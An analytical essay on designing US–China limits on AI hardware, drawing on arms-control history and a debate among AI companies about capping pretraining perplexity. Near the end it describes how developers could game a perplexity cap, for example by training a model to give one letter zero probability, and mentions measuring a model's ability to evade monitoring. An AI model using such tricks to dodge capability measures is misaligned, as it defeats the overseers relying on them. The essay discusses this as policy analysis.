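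How much hidden hardware matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Under national ceilings set at one million H100s, a secret site with 100,000 would add 10% to every total. That is less than the 39% more memory that a party could gain by choosing H100 NVLs under a cap on arithmetic alone. Memory ceilings could therefore still help two countries keep their fleets comparable, even if some hardware stayed hidden. But 10,000 secret H100s at full speed could do 10^24 operations in 28 hours, which could defeat an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training runs.

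People who know about a secret project may reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and a secret site would also need builders and suppliers. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so they could start early. Their reliability is uncertain because a government could use a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and fewer people will know about a project as AI does more of the work.

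Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for the buildings that house them, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many small sites can train a model together. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began, and those older chips would matter less as newer ones became faster.

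Memory records could help with this tracking, though a memory ceiling would not. Koopmanschap and Barten name three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and Chinese makers also supply some to Huawei. If a factory received eight million stacks, enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, but declared only 800,000 finished chips, it would have to account for the remaining 1.6 million stacks.

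## Are simple ceilings easier to agree on than complex ones?

The history of arms talks only partly supports the idea that a treaty with one limit is easier to conclude than a treaty with five. Some simple limits took years to negotiate or failed, and one of the quickest large treaties to negotiate had five ceilings.

### Why people settle on round numbers

The best-known argument for simple terms comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining between nuclear powers in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957) and later in the book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The argument relies on focal points, which are outcomes that people converge on because they stand out from the alternatives. When Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, many chose the clock at Grand Central Terminal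 at noon.

Schelling (1980) argues that focal points matter even when the parties can talk. A car salesman whose lowest price comes to $2,507.63 "is fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63". Long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, or in the shares from an earlier, unrelated deal. Governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. Parties also tend to agree on existing lines, such as rivers, old borders and the 38th parallel in Korea.

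Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. Anywhere in that range, each side knows the other could concede a little more. A negotiator who makes a concession therefore needs a recognizable place to stop, or focal point, which Schelling says can be defended by asking "If not here, where?" Someone who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but if they retreat to 49%, the other side will expect more.

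On this view, a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would be easier to defend than one of 1,037,000, even if engineers had calculated the second number more carefully. A joint cap is harder to defend this way because its numbers can't all be round at once. The matching ceilings for one million H100s include 3.35 million TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.45 gigawatts of power. Rounding bandwidth down to three million TB/s would cut that ceiling by 10%, and rounding power up to 1.5 gigawatts would raise that one by 3%.

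Zero is the most conspicuous limit. Germany and the Western Allies didn't use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and Schelling points out that "no gas" avoided the questions "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom. The two countries can't set a limit of zero on AI hardware if both want to keep using AI.

Schelling expects some focal points to favor one side. The evidence that focal points influence open negotiations is modest. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to divide disks worth small sums of money. The disks' positions on the screen had no effect on the rules. In one game the more valuable disks lay closer to the left-hand player, who earned 10% more on average over 72 matches.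 But results across the games were mixed, and many pairs waited to see who would back down first.

A political objection is that governments don't bargain like players of a game. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticizes Schelling's work as part of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military strength instead of political insight. A round number won't make agreement much easier if one government doesn't want a limit.

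### Too many obvious answers

AI hardware has several focal points, and they conflict. Suppose that the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents and China has four million, as in the earlier comparison of equal and proportional cuts, and that the two governments agree to keep the combined total at 34 million. Four simple rules would divide it very differently:

| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) |
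| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze both fleets at their present size | 30 | 4 |
| In proportion to the size of the economy | 20 | 14 |
| Equal shares | 17 | 17 |
| In proportion to population | 7 | 27 |

The calculation uses a ratio of about three to two for the economies and one to four for the populations. A negotiator could defend any of these rules in a sentence. The American side would presumably call a freeze the natural starting point, and the Chinese side would say the same of equality.

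Schelling argued that if the outcome depends on what looks obvious, bargaining skill lies in deciding how to describe the problem, and much of that happens before formal talks begin. He added that a party that dislikes the obvious answer can confuse the issue by finding "multiple definitions for all the terms". With five hardware dimensions, several number formats and disputes over what counts as HBM, such a party would have many definitions to argue over.

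### What simplicity saves

The most direct benefit of fewer ceilings is that negotiators have fewer definitions to dispute. If they have a 90% chance of settling any one definition within a year, and the disputes are independent, they have only a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finishing a treaty with five definitions in that time.

Violations of simple ceilings are also easier to recognize. If a treaty bans something completely, a single example proves a violation. If it limits the total number, inspectors have to count, and if it caps a composite index, they also have to apply a formula that few people outside the talks will understand. This matters because a government that accuses its rival of cheating has to persuade allies and its own public.

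The US Senate's voting record doesn't show that simple treaties are easier to ratify, though this is another common argument for simplicity. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 senators can always block one, and every additional clause gives them something to object to. Yet START I, with seven main ceilings, passed by 93 to 6 in 1992, while New START, with only three, passed by 71 to 26 in 2010. The Soviet Union had just collapsed when the Senate voted on START I, which probably mattered more than the number of clauses. An extra ceiling can also win votes. Senators who worried about large Soviet missiles had a reason to welcome START I's limit on throw-weight.

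### Two days at Vladivostok, then four and a half years

The Vladivostok agreement seems to be good evidence that simple ceilings are easier to agree on. In two days in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of SALT II, which set one equal limit on each side's delivery vehicles and another on those carrying several warheads. Equal limits were an obvious choice for the American side because SALT I had allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, and Congress had then asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits.

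But the two leaders were building on earlier negotiations. SALT II talks had begun in November 1972, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had worked on the terms in Moscow a month before the summit. Negotiators then needed until June 1979 to finish the treaty, mainly because the outline didn't settle how to treat cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Simple totals had made the leaders' decision easier by postponing the disputed definitions.

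Politics also caused some of the delay. Ford faced an election in 1976, and in March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed much lower totals. The Soviet government rejected them within days and insisted on the Vladivostok numbers. The final treaty kept 2,400 as its initial ceiling and 1,320 as the sublimit. This fits Schelling's view of precedent, since by then any other number would have needed a special justification.

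The simple totals also didn't stop the number of warheads from growing after SALT I. A speaker quoted in *Reflections the SALT Process* called the Vladivostok accord an advance that still permitted large increases.

A delay like this would do more damage in AI. About 55 months passed between Vladivostok and the signing of SALT II. If Nvidia's data-center chips kept improving at their historical rate, a new chip at the end of that period would do about nine times as much arithmetic as one at the start.

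### When two ceilings are easier than one

The main argument for complex ceilings is issue linkage, which means settling several questions in one deal so that each side can accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. It works when a limit that is a heavy burden for one side is a light one for the other.

Suppose country A plans to build 10 units of arithmetic and 6 of memory, while country B plans 6 of arithmetic and 10 of memory. Each country loses one point for every unit it gives up and gains 1.5 points for every unit its rival gives up.

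| Agreement | A gives up | B gives up | Result for A | Result for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic ceiling of 8 | 2 arithmetic | Nothing | −2 | +3 |
| Memory ceiling of 8 | Nothing | 2 memory | +3 | −2 |
| Both ceilings | 2 arithmetic | 2 memory | +1 | +1 |

A rejects the arithmetic ceiling on its own and B rejects the memory ceiling, but both gain from the pair.

Changing the level of a single ceiling doesn't help. If the arithmetic ceiling is between 6 and 10, only A gives anything up. If it is a lower number c, B has to give up arithmetic too, and A's net gain is 1.5 × (6 − c) − (10 − c), or −1 − 0.5c. That is negative for every c, even zero. By the same reasoning, B rejects every memory ceiling.

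The example depends on each country caring more about its rival's hardware than about its own. If each unit the rival gave up were worth 0.9 points instead of 1.5, both countries would lose 0.2 points from the pair and neither would sign. Linkage can't produce an agreement between governments that mostly want more chips for themselves.

The likely preferences of the United States and China roughly fit this pattern, since China has more to gain from limits on arithmetic and the United States from limits on memory and power. But if the limits are negotiated together, a dispute about memory could hold up a limit on arithmetic that both sides were ready to accept, and either government could create such a dispute deliberately.

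### Soldiers and tanks in Central Europe

Two negotiations in Vienna covered much the same armies in different ways. From October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, discussed limits on troops in Central Europe. The main proposal was simple. It would limit each alliance to 700,000 ground troops in the area, and to 900,000 ground and air force personnel combined. By 1978 the Warsaw Pact had accepted these equal, round numbers in principle.

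The talks still failed, because the two alliances couldn't agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact already had. In 1976 it reported about 805,000 ground troops, while NATO counted roughly 150,000 more. To reach the ceiling, the Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 troops by its own count and about 255,000 by NATO's. Some of the difference may have come from definitions, such as whether to include soldiers who did construction work. In 1985, NATO offered to begin with small withdrawals before the two sides agreed on the data, but wanted strict inspections in return. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

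New talks opened in Vienna the following month and produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, after 20 months. It covered the whole area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and gave each alliance five ceilings:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance |
| --- | --- |
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
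| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty had more ceilings than the troop proposal, but each ceiling was the same for both sides, and most were round numbers. Tanks are also easier to count than soldiers, who can move on short notice and may or may not belong to a combat unit. The negotiators left troop numbers to a separate, politically binding agreement in 1992, in which each country set its own limit.

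Linking limits on different kinds of weapons probably helped as well. NATO at first wanted to limit only ground equipment, where the Warsaw Pact was far ahead. The Warsaw Pact also wanted limits on aircraft, which it saw as a NATO strength. In May 1989, President Bush agreed to include aircraft and helicopters.

Politics changed so much between the two negotiations that comparing them can't settle the question. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. The Berlin Wall fell eleven months later, and Germany had reunited by the time the treaty was signed. Governments that were already withdrawing their forces would probably have reached some agreement in 1990 whether it had one ceiling or ten. The 20-month figure also excludes almost two years of earlier talks about what the negotiation should cover.

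The five ceilings also left gaps. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It then argued that equipment assigned to naval infantry and coastal defense units was exempt, a dispute that lasted until June 1991. A hardware treaty that ignored chips in other countries would similarly invite parties to move their chips there.

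### Seven negotiations

The table puts these cases beside the main nuclear negotiations. The durations run from the start of formal talks and include interruptions.

| Negotiation | What it limited | Dates | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I interim agreement | Missile launchers and submarines | 1969–1972 | 2.5 |
| SALT II | Four nested totals, plus limits on each missile and bomber | 1972–1979 | 6.6 |
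| Central European troop talks | Troop totals | 1973–1989 | 15.3, no treaty |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | One class of missile, at zero | 1981–1987 | 6 |
| START I | Seven main ceilings | 1982–1991 | 9 |
| Conventional forces treaty | Five weapon categories | 1989–1990 | 1.7 |
| New START | Three ceilings | 2009–2010 | About 1 |

Among signed treaties, the simpler ones took 1, 2.5 and 6 years to negotiate and the more complex ones took 1.7, 6.6 and 9, a slight advantage for the simpler ones. That advantage is no longer clear if the failed troop talks are added to the simpler group.

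Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and they aren't independent. Washington and Moscow led all of them, and later negotiators reused earlier work. New START was quick partly because START I had already supplied definitions and inspection methods. Governments also tend to accept more ceilings when they are attempting something harder, such as deep cuts, so a complex treaty might take longer even if its complexity caused none of the delay.

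The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best evidence that simplicity isn't enough to secure agreement. President Reagan proposed eliminating a whole class of these missiles in November 1981, which is about as simple as a limit can be. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal but accepted a broader version six years later under Gorbachev. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the deal surprised almost everybody because relations had been terrible shortly before.

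These cases suggest that political will mattered most, followed by whether both sides could count the items being limited. The number of ceilings seems to have mattered less than either, though the evidence for that ranking is weak.

### One yardstick for AI models

AI companies are now having a similar argument about a single measure. The argument is only an analogy for a US–China treaty, because it is between companies and concerns AI models rather than the hardware that runs them.

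*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models from going below a certain score. The measurement comes from pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning.

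In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

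Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

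| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A cap on arithmetic alone has the same weakness. Kaplan also expects companies to respond by shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behavior.

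Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that they could change training to make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it would pass any limit while remaining very capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler versions. Hardware limits are harder to game because a laboratory can measure a chip's memory directly.

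The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki and Kaplan both accept more than one measure. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Even a simple measure like pretraining loss needs a common definition first, since each company currently measures it on its own data and in its own units.

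Simplicity helped start the discussion. Within two weeks of Pachocki's proposal, two rival companies had published data they normally keep secret. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the numbers are useful even before anyone can compare them across companies. But the companies have not yet agreed on a limit.

### A headline number with an annex

A treaty could combine a simple limit on the total with detailed rules in an annex. Leaders would announce, for example, that neither country may have more than a certain number of H100-equivalents. The annex would define the test for arithmetic, list the chips that count and limit how much memory may accompany them. New START is structured this way, with three central limits in a short main text and a much longer protocol.

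The risk is that the real bargaining moves into the annex, where the public is less likely to notice it. Suppose both sides had the same headline ceiling, and the annex allowed an average of 200 GB of memory per H100-equivalent. Fleets of H200s (141 GB) or GB200s (76 GB) would comply, but the mix of chips that Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 (about 207 GB) would not.

The Vladivostok talks suggest that negotiators would do better to settle the most disputed definitions before announcing the headline number. If leaders don't want to wait, they could agree to count disputed hardware at the higher of the two proposed values until experts resolve the dispute. The hardware's owner would then have a reason to settle quickly, although the other side would have a reason to delay.

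### Few ceilings, revised on a schedule

The other compromise is to begin with one or two ceilings and add or change others at fixed dates. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, which they consider incomplete, partly because they hope it would establish a standard that companies could improve over time. The danger is that governments treat the first limit as sufficient and lose interest in the rest. Larsen and colleagues think the value of having any standard probably outweighs this risk for AI models.

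They also warn that if a perplexity cap doesn't restrict research on better algorithms, companies can keep discovering them and use them all at once when the cap is relaxed. Similarly, a party to a hardware limit could expand its chip factories during the first period and fill any new allowance within weeks of a revision.

A simple temporary ceiling can hold longer than planned. SALT I expired in October 1977, before SALT II was ready, but both governments said they would keep observing its limits. However, the number of warheads, which SALT I didn't cover, kept increasing, and each new missile made a later limit harder to accept. Negotiators on AI hardware could reduce this problem by setting a generous memory ceiling at the start, even one that neither fleet would reach for years, and tightening it at the first review. Agreeing early on what to count would leave only the number to negotiate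 at that review.
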